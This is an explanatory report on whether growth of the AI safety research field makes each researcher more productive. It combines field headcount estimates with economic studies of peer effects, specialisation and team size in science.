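# Does a larger AI safety research community make each researcher more productive?

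## What the claim says, and how large the field is

AI safety research is work on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, especially catastrophic harm. Its technical side includes interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model), tests for dangerous capabilities, and methods for controlling systems that may not behave as their makers intend. Its non-technical side covers policy, governance and advocacy. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. The guide urges further growth. One possible reason is that each researcher might get more done when there are more of them.

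That would be a network effect, where the number of people in a community changes how much each member gets from it. The telephone is the usual example. The only person in a town with a telephone can't call anyone, and each neighbour who buys one makes the first telephone more useful. The effect can also be negative. If everyone in town calls at the same hour and the exchange is overloaded, each new subscriber makes the service slightly worse for the rest.

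This report treats the benefit a researcher gets from the community as the amount of useful work he or she can finish in a year. A researcher in a field of 600 may find a collaborator, a ready-made dataset or a reader who spots a mistake that a researcher in a field of 30 would have had to do without. The researcher in the larger field may also find that somebody else has already published the same result.

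### Total output, output per head and the marginal researcher

Total output is all the useful research the community produces in a year, and output per head is that total divided by the number of researchers. The marginal researcher is the next person to join, and their contribution is the resulting change in total output, including their effect on everyone else. Someone who publishes nothing but maintains software that fifty colleagues rely on may contribute a great deal. A researcher's contribution is negative if they write two papers but take up supervisors' time that would have produced three.

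A simple formula connects the three:

Y = cN^β

Here Y is total output, N is the number of researchers, c is a constant (what one researcher would produce alone) and β is the scaling exponent. Dividing Y by N gives output per researcher, cN^(β−1), which rises with N only if β is above 1. Differentiating Y with respect to N gives the contribution of the marginal researcher, βcN^(β−1), which is β times output per researcher.

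That contribution has two parts. The newcomer does an average person's work, and also changes everyone else's combined output by (β−1) times the average person's output. A β of 1.2 means the newcomer raises colleagues' combined output by a fifth of an average person's output, and a β of 0.75 means the newcomer reduces it by a quarter of an average person's output.

The formula can be applied to recent estimates of the field's growth. In two counts published on the forums where AI safety researchers discuss their work, Stephen McAleese estimated that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where one FTE is one person working full time) in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Suppose for the moment that the field exactly doubled.

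| β | Total output, 2025 relative to 2022 | Output per head | Contribution of the next researcher in 2025 (2022 average output = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.30 times | up 15% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 2.00 times | the same | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | down 16% | 0.63 |

In the bottom row, each researcher gets less done than before, but the field produces 68% more, which is what about 205 extra people would have added at the old rate. The question for a funder is whether the 0.63 of a 2022 researcher's output that one more person adds is worth a salary, and it easily could be if the problem matters enough. The case for growing the field therefore doesn't need β above 1, as long as the marginal contribution is positive and worth its cost. The claim that growth makes each researcher more productive does need β above 1, and evidence that a bigger field achieves more in total doesn't establish that.

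There is a tension here with the most common reason for counting AI safety researchers at all. People usually count them to show that the area is neglected, on the reasoning that one more person matters most where few are working. That reasoning assumes diminishing returns. In the formula, the marginal contribution falls as N grows if β is below 1 and rises if β is above 1. Over any given range of sizes, then, one cannot argue both that newcomers are especially valuable because the field is small and that they will become more valuable as it fills up. (One could hold the second view for a very small field and the first for a larger one. The formula keeps β constant, which is a simplification, and a real community might have increasing returns at 50 people and diminishing returns at 5,000.)

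McAleese's 2022 projection of output in effect sets β at 1. He used Lotka's law, a pattern in publishing in which the number of authors with x articles is roughly C/x^n, where C is the number with a single article. He found that an n of 2.3 fitted six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion: about 80 people with one post, 16 with two, 6 with three, and so on. Doubling C doubles each of these groups, and therefore the total number of posts, because the projection holds the shape of the distribution fixed. This is a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence about network effects because it assumes that the field's size doesn't affect how much each person writes. McAleese also warned that more posts do not necessarily bring faster progress, since extra people help most when a large problem can be split into parts that they can work on separately.

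Even a good measurement of output per researcher in 2022 and 2025 would not isolate the network effect, which is the part of the change caused by the number of other researchers. The average could fall because newcomers are less experienced, even if no one became less productive, or rise because computing got cheaper over those three years. Measured values of β for whole sciences have the same problem.

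### McAleese's counts

McAleese listed organisations and estimated how many people worked full time on AI safety at each in 2022. He drew on staff pages, publication records, LinkedIn and information from people who worked there. His technical entries summed to 277 (range 99 to 558) and his non-technical entries to 86 (range 41 to 203), which he rounded to 300 and 100. The 277 includes a single estimate of 80 for people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers and students.

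In 2025 he repeated the exercise with a longer list. He used an AI research tool to find organisations, then made what he described as an intuitive guess at each headcount from the team page, LinkedIn and published work. He estimated just over 600 FTEs at about 70 technical organisations and 500 at 49 non-technical ones, or about 1,100 in total. The curves he fitted to the technical data grow by 24% a year for organisations and 21% a year for FTEs. He gave a growth rate of roughly 30% a year for both non-technical organisations and their FTEs.

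Readers suggested corrections in both directions. An academic said that the estimate counted people at AI safety organisations, and so missed those who work on the subject in university departments or companies without using the label. The same reader thought it probably missed Chinese research institutes too. Other errors made the count too high. One organisation appeared twice, and McAleese had entered a Cambridge centre at 25 FTEs, though one of its members thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions to past years had all been upwards, as they would be if he kept discovering people who had worked on AI safety for years. This reader suggested that the true 2025 figure might be 50 to 100% higher, which would put technical AI safety at 900 to 1,200.

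McAleese replied that the upward revisions came partly from the longer list and partly from a change in the model. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding. The 2025 version gives each organisation its present headcount in every year since it began, which makes the early field look too big. He agreed with a reader that about 50 FTEs was too many for 2015.

The estimate of β depends on the ratio between the two counts, so an undercount matters less if it is equally large in both years. If both counts miss half of the field, the ratio is still two and the estimate does not change, but if the later count has better coverage, the estimate can be badly wrong. The 2025 entries for organisations that already existed in 2022 add up to roughly 400 FTEs, compared with the 300 that McAleese counted in 2022. The 400 is probably too high for 2022, since many of these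 groups have grown, but part of the doubling may still be due to better record-keeping. In the bottom row of the table, total output rose 1.68 times. With a starting field of 300, that gives a β of 0.75, a negative network effect, while a starting field of 400 gives about 1.28, a positive one.

In late April 2026, people who study hiring in AI safety were still asking for a reliable count of the whole field. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) covers only four companies. It reports that the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train and house people in the field, that fellowships will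 train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026. That is more than three times McAleese's technical headcount of the year before, though fellowships are temporary and many fellows will not stay.

### Who counts as an AI safety researcher

Much of the disagreement over the field's size is about definitions. In January 2023 80,000 Hours estimated that 400 people were working directly on reducing the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000 and about three quarters of them in technical research. It excluded people still building up their skills, engineers building systems that safety researchers might use but that had another main purpose, and work on other harms from AI that might help only indirectly. Even under these strict rules, its three methods gave mean estimates of 196 technical FTEs from a database of people and organisations, 267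 from McAleese's 2022 list, and 580 from a method that counted relevant academic work.

Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) had addressed the academic question earlier. Leech started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimated what share of their work bears on controlling very advanced systems. The first part of that share is short-term safety work, multiplied by the fraction that carries over to the long-term problem. The second is work on making systems more capable, multiplied by the fraction that doubles as short-term safety work and then by the same carry-over fraction. Making a system robust to noise, for example, serves both purposes, since an unreliable system is less useful and less safe. Leech then discounted this academic work by 80% relative to dedicated work. If only 1% of the work of 90,000 people were relevant,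 it would still amount to 900 FTEs, or 180 after the discount. By comparison, Leech could find 37 full-time people among the 94 who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum. He concluded that the academic contribution was at least of the same order as that of the dedicated field, but warned readers not to trust the model's average outputs.

The replies mostly disputed the discount. One commenter thought that the core problems need focused attention and that people working on something else will seldom solve them by accident, and guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work by value. The same commenter noted that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, then named two from the dedicated field in 2019 alone that Leech considered more significant. Another pointed out that nobody would call animal welfare well staffed just because many academics study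 animals.

These are good objections if the aim is to show how neglected the problem is, but they matter less for the question of network effects. A professor with no interest in catastrophic risk still raises safety researchers' output if they use the professor's methods. Even if such people should be left out of N, it may be wrong to ignore them when explaining why output per head went up.

Counting staff at AI companies raises the same difficulty. McAleese's 2025 list gives Anthropic 40 technical FTEs, and he tried to include only teams working full time on technical safety. A few months later Glass.ai put the company's figure at 119, but Mint explains that this included security work, temporary fellows and people who report software flaws for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low and declined to supply their own. Anthropic argued that safety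 is part of the work of all its key teams. That may well be true, but it also makes the number of safety researchers there nearly impossible to determine from outside.

Broader definitions of AI safety give a much larger field. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that AI safety made up only 2% of AI research, but this still came to about 30,000 papers in five years, too many for a few hundred people to have written. The Observatory's definition went beyond existential risk to include problems such as bias. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, a small organisation that runs introductory courses, now hold full-time AI safety roles. That is almost as many as McAleese's total of 1,100 for the whole field, so the two figures almost certainly use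 different definitions of an AI safety role.

The right definition of the field depends on the purpose, but the output and the headcount have to cover the same people. Dividing the Observatory's paper count by McAleese's researcher count would give an absurdly high output per head. If the wider literature grew faster than the dedicated field, that ratio would rise, which would look like a network effect.

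Several mechanisms could push β up or down. Colleagues teach and correct one another, and a larger field can support more specialists and shared tools. But newcomers take time to train, separate groups repeat each other's work, some steps have to wait for others, and more people compete for the same posts, grants and readers. A large community may also settle too early on a few ideas. These effects depend on whose work a researcher reads and uses, which may be a much smaller group than the whole field. AI systems that do research would also add another kind of worker.

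## Learning from colleagues: studies of scientists who were lost or moved

A larger community may raise each member's output because researchers learn from one another. A colleague may suggest an idea, spot the flaw in an experiment before six months have gone into it, or know of a paper that already answers the question. Colleagues also pass on know-how that nobody has written down. *Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks* (Balzer and Benlahlou, 2026) gives the example of recombinant DNA, a technique for joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. It spread slowly at first because scientists had to learn it from people who already used it.

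Colleagues who give this kind of help are often not listed as authors on the paper. Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, recalls that Werner Heisenberg and Niels Bohr spent days and nights in Copenhagen in 1926 discussing quantum mechanics. Heisenberg formulated the uncertainty principle early in 1927, while Bohr was on holiday, and published it that year. Colleagues may also affect how hard people work. Supermarket cashiers speed up when they sit near a fast colleague, and a scientist may try to keep up with a colleague in the next office.

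Economists call all of these peer effects, meaning changes in one researcher's output caused by the number or quality of colleagues. A field can double in size without its average member getting any better, and in that case only an effect of the number of colleagues would make each researcher more productive.

### Why good departments prove little

Suppose the physicists at a famous university publish four papers a year each, and physicists elsewhere publish two. Those at the famous university may publish more because of their colleagues, but strong physicists and strong departments also choose each other, so the same people might have published four papers a year anywhere.

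Measuring how much colleagues help one another is hard for other reasons too. A new laboratory raises everyone's output at once, which can be mistaken for the effect of good colleagues. If Anna's work improves Ben's and Ben's improves Anna's, we can't tell from the correlation between their output how much each helped the other. It is also hard to identify a scientist's peers, because the person who influences them most may work down the corridor or write to them from another city.

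A natural experiment avoids much of this. It is an event, such as a sudden death, that changes a researcher's colleagues for reasons unrelated to the researcher's own work. A study can then compare people who lost a colleague with similar people who didn't. If output falls from ten papers to eight in the first group and from ten to nine in the second over the same years, the loss of the colleague accounts for one paper. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that output in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

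How much researchers benefit from their peers may depend on the kind of peer. Borjas and Doran, in *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), distinguish between collaborators, colleagues and competitors. There is much better evidence that researchers benefit from their collaborators than that they benefit from other people in the same building.

### Losing a co-author

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied the sudden deaths of eminent scientists. They began with 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5% of the relevant American labour market, who stood out for their grants, citations, patents or honours. From these they picked 112 who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They left out another 136 because colleagues could have foreseen the deaths and might have adjusted beforehand. On average, the 112 died at 57, having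 published about 140 papers and written with 47 coauthors at American medical schools.

This gave them 5,267 co-authors to follow. They matched 96% of these to co-authors of stars who had not died, choosing people with a similar career age, publication record and history of collaboration. They counted everyone's papers each year, giving more weight to papers in journals whose articles attract more citations.

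After a star's death, the co-authors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the matched group. Part of this drop was the loss of joint papers with the star, but the co-authors' output of papers written without the star also fell, by 5.3%. The drop took three or four years to become clear, and Azoulay and colleagues found no sign of a recovery. As a check, they assigned random dates of death to the stars of the matched co-authors, and they found no effect using the same method.

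Azoulay and colleagues argue that co-authors mainly lost a source of ideas, rather than skills that a working team could not replace or help in getting grants, posts and introductions. They tested this by looking at which co-authors suffered most. The table converts their estimates into percentages.

| Group of co-authors | Fall in output, this group | Fall in output, other co-authors | Evidence of a difference |
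|---|---|---|---|
| Topics closest to the star's (top quarter) | 17% | 6% | significant at the 5% level |
| Star in the top quarter for citations | 11% | 3% | significant at the 10% level only |
| Always in the middle of the author list | none | 9% | significant at the 10% level only |
| Wrote with the star in the last three years | 10% | 8% | not significant |
| Star in the top quarter for funding | 9% | 7% | not significant |
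| At the same institution as the star | 5% | 9% | not significant |
| Trained by the star | 3% | 8% | not significant |

(For co-authors with the closest topics, the paper's own text gives a fall of 12.2%. This matches the extra loss in that group rather than the whole of it.)

The evidence fits the theory about missing skills poorly. The average pair had written fewer than three papers together, the last of them nine years before the death, so most co-authors had no joint project to disrupt. The evidence fits the theory about opening doors no better. If that theory were right, losses should be larger for former trainees and for co-authors of stars who were well funded or had links to the panels that award federal medical grants. Azoulay and colleagues found no reliable difference for any of these groups, though they couldn't rule out other kinds of influence, such as a star recommending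 a co-author's work to a journal editor.

Co-authors' losses were larger when they worked on the same topics as the star and when other scientists cited the star heavily, as we would expect if the star had been supplying ideas. This evidence is only suggestive, because when Azoulay and colleagues split the co-authors into four groups by how close their topics were to the star's, they couldn't rule out that the effect was the same in all four.

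Co-authors in the middle of the author list seem to have lost nothing. In the life sciences, these are usually the contributors who have the least contact with the senior author, so being in the same field as a great scientist, and even sharing a paper, may bring little benefit without some personal contact. The effect was also smaller for older co-authors, and was not detectable among those more than 25 years past their degree.

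Waldinger found larger losses among scientists in Nazi Germany. In April 1933 the new government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most German professors. By the end of 1934 the universities had dismissed 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians. Waldinger compiled the names and leading-journal papers of everyone who taught these subjects at the 33 German universities between 1925 and 1938, and followed those who stayed. A physicist who lost a co-author of average quality became about 13% less productive, and a chemist about 16.5%. The loss was greater if the co-author was better than average. Mathematicians seldom wrote together, so Waldinger could not test for the same effect among them.

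The two studies have different results for old collaborations. In Germany, only scientists who had written with the dismissed person within the previous four years lost output. In the American study, people who had not written with the star for more than three years still lost about 8% of theirs. This is possibly because many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and continued their research. Their former co-authors could hardly work with them any longer but could still read their new papers, whereas a star who died also stopped publishing. That would mean close partners benefit from contact with a scientist, while a wider circle benefits from reading the scientist's work. But this explanation fits poorly with the finding that people in the middle of the author list lost nothing, so the difference remains unexplained.

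### Losing the people down the corridor

The German dismissals also make it possible to study the effect of department colleagues, because they hit departments unevenly. Göttingen, one of the leading universities of the time, lost 40% of its physicists and almost 60% of its mathematicians, but none of its chemists. The universities were slow to replace people because the dismissed professors still had pension rights, and the German states didn't want to pay both a pension and a new salary for the same chair.

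A physicist who stayed in one of the affected departments therefore had fewer colleagues for years afterwards. Those colleagues were usually weaker too, since the dismissed physicists had published more than average and been cited more. But some departments lost below-average physicists, so their average quality rose as they shrank. This variation allowed Waldinger to estimate the effect of the number of colleagues separately from the effect of their quality.

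He found neither. Compared with their own earlier records, scientists in departments that lost many colleagues did about as well as scientists in departments that lost nobody. The result was the same when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism, such as theoretical physics. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger 2012), adds that even very high-quality scientists had no effect on the productivity of those around them.

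Waldinger's finding of no effect seems fairly robust. The obvious side effects of the dismissals, disruption and heavier teaching for those who remained, would have made colleagues look more valuable than they were. Waldinger also checked for things that could have hidden a real loss. Scientists who stayed in departments with dismissals were no more likely than those in other departments to gain promotion or to have signed a public declaration of support for Hitler. He also found no signs that extra grants had made up for the missing colleagues. When he repeated the analysis as if the dismissals had happened in 1930, he found no difference between departments with and without dismissals, which suggests that they had been on similar paths before 1933.

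These findings don't show that colleagues are useless, because most of these professors' close collaborators were somewhere else, or were students and assistants. Only about 4% of the physicists' papers, 5% of the chemists' and 3% of the mathematicians' were joint work with another faculty member at the same university. The American results are similar, since co-authors at the star's own institution lost no more than distant ones. Azoulay and colleagues were cautious about this result, because an institution may give the survivors extra help, and because the death of a powerful colleague also changes who gets laboratory space.

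Some economists have suggested that local colleagues stopped mattering when communication became cheap. Waldinger mentions a study of economics and finance faculties that found positive effects in the 1970s and 1980s and negative ones in the 1990s, though it did not account for good researchers choosing good places. His own result counts against the idea, because German scientists of the 1920s and 1930s had the post but no e-mail, and their departments still had no measurable effect on their productivity.

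Doctoral students are an exception. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of the local faculty was very important for how PhD students turned out, although it did not affect professors. Its explanation is that students do not yet belong to a professional network outside their own university. This may matter for AI safety, a young field in which many people are at an early stage. But the students benefited from better teachers, which does not imply that they would benefit from more fellow students, who would compete for the same teachers' time.

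### Gaining a colleague: the French economists

Bosquet, Combes, Henry and Mayer (2022) studied arrivals instead of losses, among economists at French universities. France runs a national contest for professors and assigns the winners to universities centrally. The lowest-ranked winners must choose from the places that remain, so whether a university receives a labour economist or a trade specialist in this way is largely a matter of chance.

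Their main estimates concern the number of colleagues and their average productivity. *A Nonparametric Test for Cross-Unit Spillovers* (Comola, Comunello and Gupta, 2026) reproduces these estimates. They measured output as articles divided by the number of authors. The productivity of the whole department had no detectable effect. For colleagues in the same field of economics, however, one more publication a year in the colleagues' average went with about 0.6 more publications by the economist. The effect was smaller for women (about 0.4, compared with 0.7 for men) and declined with age.

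The number of colleagues made almost no difference. Its estimated effect was between 0.000 and 0.001 in the regressions that treat each field of economics separately, and 0.092 in the regression that adds all the fields together. The second estimate just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

If researchers' output depends on the quality of their colleagues but not the number, as these results suggest, hiring raises a department's output per person only when the new people are better than those already there. Suppose that ten economists work in the same field at one university and each publishes one article a year. An eleventh arrives who publishes half an article a year, which lowers the average among each person's colleagues from 1 to 0.95. If a person's output falls by 0.6 articles for each one-article drop in that average, each of the ten then produces 0.03 fewer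 articles a year. Together they lose 0.3, more than half of what the newcomer adds. If the newcomer instead publishes one article a year, the others' output doesn't change, and if the newcomer publishes one and a half, the others together gain 0.3.

The example takes the estimate of 0.6 at face value, which is probably too generous. The estimate comes from ordinary regressions that control for differences between individuals, between universities, and between fields in each year. They don't control for the possibility that a university with a strong reputation in labour economics attracts labour economists who would have published a lot anyway. The contest is there to deal with this sorting problem. The regressions also assume that a weak colleague does as much harm as a strong one does good, which is hard to believe, since people can stop going to the weak colleague for advice.

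They also assume that one more colleague has the same effect in a department of five as in a department of fifty. If small departments gained from each arrival and large ones lost, a single straight line fitted to all of them might be flat. Comola and colleagues designed a test for such patterns. They first fit a model in which colleagues have no effect, then check whether flexible curves based on the colleagues' characteristics or output explain any of the remaining variation. They rejected the hypothesis of no effect in all six versions of the French analysis they tested, including the two in which Bosquet and colleagues had found no effect.

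This is a reason to doubt that scientists influence only colleagues in their own field, but not evidence that larger departments are better. The test can detect that people's outputs depend on one another, but not whether they help or hinder each other, or by how much. It also combines the number of colleagues with their productivity, so either could be responsible. Comola and colleagues count a result as positive if any one of three tests is positive. With a 5% chance of a false positive on each, the overall chance could be as high as 15%.

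### Whether one person's effort encourages another's

The studies so far examine what happens when a colleague disappears or arrives. Another question is what happens when an existing collaborator does more. Economists call two people's efforts substitutes if one does less when the other does more, as often happens with housemates and the washing-up, and complements if one person's work makes it more worthwhile for the other to work.

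A simple model makes the difference precise. Let a be what a researcher would produce alone, and suppose that each unit of output by a collaborator changes the researcher's own output by φ:

y_i = a + φ × (the sum of the outputs of i's collaborators)

Efforts are complements if φ is positive and substitutes if it is negative. If Anna works with Ben and Ben works with Carla, Anna's output raises Ben's, which in turn raises Carla's, with a further factor of φ at each step. A researcher's output therefore depends on a sum over all the chains that lead to them through the network, in which longer chains count for less. Network theorists call this sum Katz–Bonacich centrality.

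If everybody has the same number of collaborators, d, then everybody produces the same amount:

y = a / (1 − φd)

This requires φd to be less than 1, since otherwise output would grow without limit. With φ at 0.02 and five collaborators each, people produce 11% more than they would alone. The formula does not include the size of the field, so if a field grows from 300 to 600 and everyone still has five collaborators, output per head doesn't change. If the growth allows everyone to have ten, output per head rises by 12.5%, which over one doubling corresponds to a β of about 1.17. So even when efforts are complements, there is a network effect only if a larger field gives people more collaborators or better ones.

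Balzer and Benlahlou extended this model and tested it on all cancer-related publications and patents. Their version has two networks, one of co-authors and one of co-inventors, and lets papers and patents influence each other. They found that efforts were complements, and that both authors and inventors produced more when they were more central in their networks. Researchers who published more also patented more as a result, but they detected no effect in the other direction. They also found that peer effects were not confined to prominent researchers, which matters here because most new entrants to a field will not be prominent.

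The evidence for cause and effect is weaker here than in the studies of deaths and dismissals, because collaborators choose one another and productive people get more offers to collaborate. To address this, Balzer and Benlahlou predicted who would work together from characteristics such as whether two people belonged to the same institution, and used the predictions to isolate the effect of collaboration. They also allowed for differences between communities within the network. But people at the same hospital share equipment and patients as well as ideas, so a predicted link may partly reflect these other advantages.

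### From losing a star to adding a newcomer

The small percentage losses in *Superstar Extinction* add up across a star's co-authors. If 47 co-authors each lose 5.3% of the work they do without the star, together they lose about two and a half times what one of them produces, in addition to the loss of the star's own papers. If every newcomer raised colleagues' output this much, the scaling exponent β would be about 3.5 (1 for the newcomer's own work and 2.5 for the effect on colleagues), and a field that doubled in size would produce about eleven times as much.

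No field behaves like this, because most newcomers aren't stars. Even among the elite scientists in the American data, the effect was smaller when the star who died was less cited. When the star was outside the top quarter for citations, co-authors' output fell by about 3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the deaths of "humdrum" co-authors would not produce effects of similar size.

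A more realistic calculation might assume that one newcomer in twenty becomes such a star, since the American stars came from the top 5% of their profession, and that the other nineteen have no effect on anyone. Two and a half divided by twenty is 0.125, which gives a β of about 1.1. A field that grew from 300 to 600 researchers would gain 15 stars, and output per head would rise by about 9%.

This is only a rough guide, and several of its assumptions are doubtful. One is that the proportion of stars stays the same as the field grows, though the most able and committed people may well have joined early. Another is that the new star's collaborators would otherwise have had nobody comparable to work with. The calculation also leaves out everything that gets worse with size, but it leaves out some benefits too, such as those to people who use a star's work without being coauthors, and any help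 that ordinary researchers give one another. The life sciences may also be a poor model for AI safety. Azoulay and colleagues noted that collaboration may work differently where progress depends more on expensive equipment, and a good deal of AI safety research needs large amounts of computing.

The effect of losing a researcher is also an imperfect guide to the effect of gaining one. A death breaks relationships that took years to form, whereas established researchers have to take time from their own work or existing partners to build relationships with a newcomer. A death may also make room for others. Azoulay and colleagues suggested that another group of scientists might expand as the star's own circle shrank. The German and French studies are more relevant to ordinary growth, because the German dismissals removed whole groups of scientists and the French contest brought in new ones.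 Neither study gives much support to the idea that having more colleagues makes researchers more productive.

However, none of these studies can detect an effect shared by everyone in a field. Germany lost nearly one in seven of its physicists within two years. Suppose this made every remaining German physicist 10% less productive, because fewer people were left to read drafts, referee papers and organise conferences. Output would then have fallen equally in departments with and without dismissals, and Waldinger's method would have shown no effect, because difference in differences subtracts any change common to both groups. The French regressions likewise remove anything that changes for a whole field of economics in a given year. The American study compares the co-authors of dead stars with other medical researchers of the same period, so it would miss a benefit that all of them shared.

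These studies measure the value of having a particular person close by, in the same network or building. They can't measure what a researcher gains from belonging to a field of 600 rather than 300, if that gain reaches everyone in the field. Measuring it would require an event that enlarged some fields and not others, such as the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States in the 1990s, though their arrival also increased competition for jobs.

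## Specialisation, collaboration and shared tools

A researcher can benefit from a larger field without learning anything from its new members. A newcomer who is good at statistics can do that work for the others, or a newcomer can write software that everybody needs, so the others don't have to. Some of these benefits reach people who have never met the newcomer.

### Narrower roles

A researcher working alone to find out whether a language model will deceive its users has to design the tests, write the software that runs them, analyse the results and learn enough about the model's training to interpret them. In a group of four, each person can take one of these jobs and become better at it than someone who divides their time among all four.

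Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, built a model of this gain and what limits it. Making a product involves many tasks, all of them necessary. Workers start out identical, and each divides the time for a task between learning the skill and using it. A worker who takes on half as many tasks has twice as much time for each, and gets more than twice as much done on it because some of the extra time goes into learning. If the n members of a team share the tasks equally, output per person is

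gn^p

where g is a constant and p is larger when training pays off more. The whole team produces n times as much, or gn^(1+p), so a field that worked as a single team would have a scaling exponent β of 1 + p.

If this were the whole story, everyone should join one enormous team. They don't, because specialists have to fit their work together. People have more reason to shirk when they get a smaller share of the result, a specialist whom nobody can replace can hold out for a better deal, and misunderstandings multiply. Becker and Murphy therefore subtract a coordination cost for each member, which also grows with the team:

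output per person = gn^p − kn^q

k sets the level of the cost and q sets how fast it grows. Since q is larger than p, the cost eventually exceeds the gain. Output per person is highest at a team size of (pg/qk)^(1/(q−p)), where one more member would add as much to the cost as to the gain. The table uses invented values that keep the arithmetic easy (g = 10, k = 1, p = 0.5, q = 1).

| Team size | Gain from specialising, per person | Coordination cost, per person | Net output per person |
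|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 49 | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With these values, each new arrival in a field of ten people raises output per head. A field of 50 does best as two separate teams of 25, so its members each produce no more than they would in a field of 25. Specialisation therefore raises β above 1 only until the field can fill one team of the best size. After that, it neither raises nor lowers output per head, provided people can split into separate teams.

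Becker and Murphy thought that most occupations had passed this point. Every large city has several paediatricians with nearly the same skills. If the size of the market were limiting specialisation, as Adam Smith argued it does in a village too small for a full-time porter, each would have taken up a narrower speciality. They stay general because parents often don't know what is wrong with a child, and would have to take the child to one narrow specialist after another. Historians could likewise become more expert by studying only a few years each, but they would then depend on whoever studied the years before and after.

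The same test gives a rough indication for AI safety. Several organisations employ people who do similar interpretability work or test models for similar dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a lack of people is no longer the main limit on further specialisation. The test is weak, though, because specialists who look alike may differ in quality or serve separate markets, as Becker and Murphy admitted, and two people with the same job title may know quite different things.

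Their model also implies that a field which has reached the best team size can still gain by making coordination easier. If k falls by half in the example, the best team size rises from 25 to 100 and output per person doubles to 50. People can make coordination easier by learning part of each other's subject, as economists do when they take law degrees. A policy researcher who learns some machine learning may bring the same benefit.

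### The burden of knowledge

People may also specialise because there is too much for one person to learn. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. They can study for longer or learn a narrower subject, but if they narrow their subject they need colleagues who know the rest. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed a third engineer, Federico Faggin.

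Jones looked for these responses in 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological categories he examined. The average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade. He found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors in public records, and they were not a random sample. Inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely each decade to switch to another technology between patents.

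He then compared technologies, measuring the knowledge behind each patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents that those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams and more specialised inventors, but those inventors weren't noticeably older when they started. The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. Jones argues that people would avoid a field that demanded longer training for the same income, so inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge learn a narrower subject instead.

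There is also some evidence that new knowledge causes collaboration. *Collaboration, Stars, and the Changing Organization of Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2015) describes earlier work on the collapse of the Soviet Union, which suddenly released research previously hidden from the rest of the world. Collaboration increased as a result.

In Becker and Murphy's model, specialising makes people more productive. In Jones's account, it only partly offsets the growing burden of knowledge, because inventors who know less of their subject can do less by themselves. Teams can therefore grow while output per head falls, and Jones used this burden to explain why patents per research worker had been falling. A larger field helps researchers divide up what there is to know, but they also produce more work for one another to read.

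AI safety is a young field, so newcomers probably have less field-specific literature to master than newcomers to physics do, although many also have to learn machine learning. If so, narrow roles are less useful to the field now than they will be later, and a rise in output per researcher from specialisation could come from the field's age rather than its size.

### Large teams and large fields

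The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. The growth of fields explains at most 9% of this increase, because when the number of researchers in a subfield doubled, its teams grew by only about 2%. A field of 600 can work as 300 pairs or as 60 teams of ten, so evidence about large teams is only indirect evidence about large communities. It is still relevant to what a field could gain by using its extra people to form bigger teams.

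By 2000, papers with several authors received 2.1 times as many citations as papers with one. Citations don't distinguish a new idea from a useful refinement of an old one, however. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, tried to tell these apart. Their study, which appeared in *Nature* in 2019, covered more than 40 million papers as well as patents and software projects. They used a disruption index:

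D = (A − B) / (A + B + R)

A is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite the references but not the paper. D is close to 1 if later papers cite the paper without its references, in which case it has presumably replaced them, and close to −1 if they always cite the references too, in which case the paper has developed existing work.

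Wu and colleagues found that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Large teams often do different kinds of work from small ones, but about two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist. The pattern did not appear in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, which the data left out. AI researchers also publish mainly at conferences, so it is unclear whether the finding applies to them.

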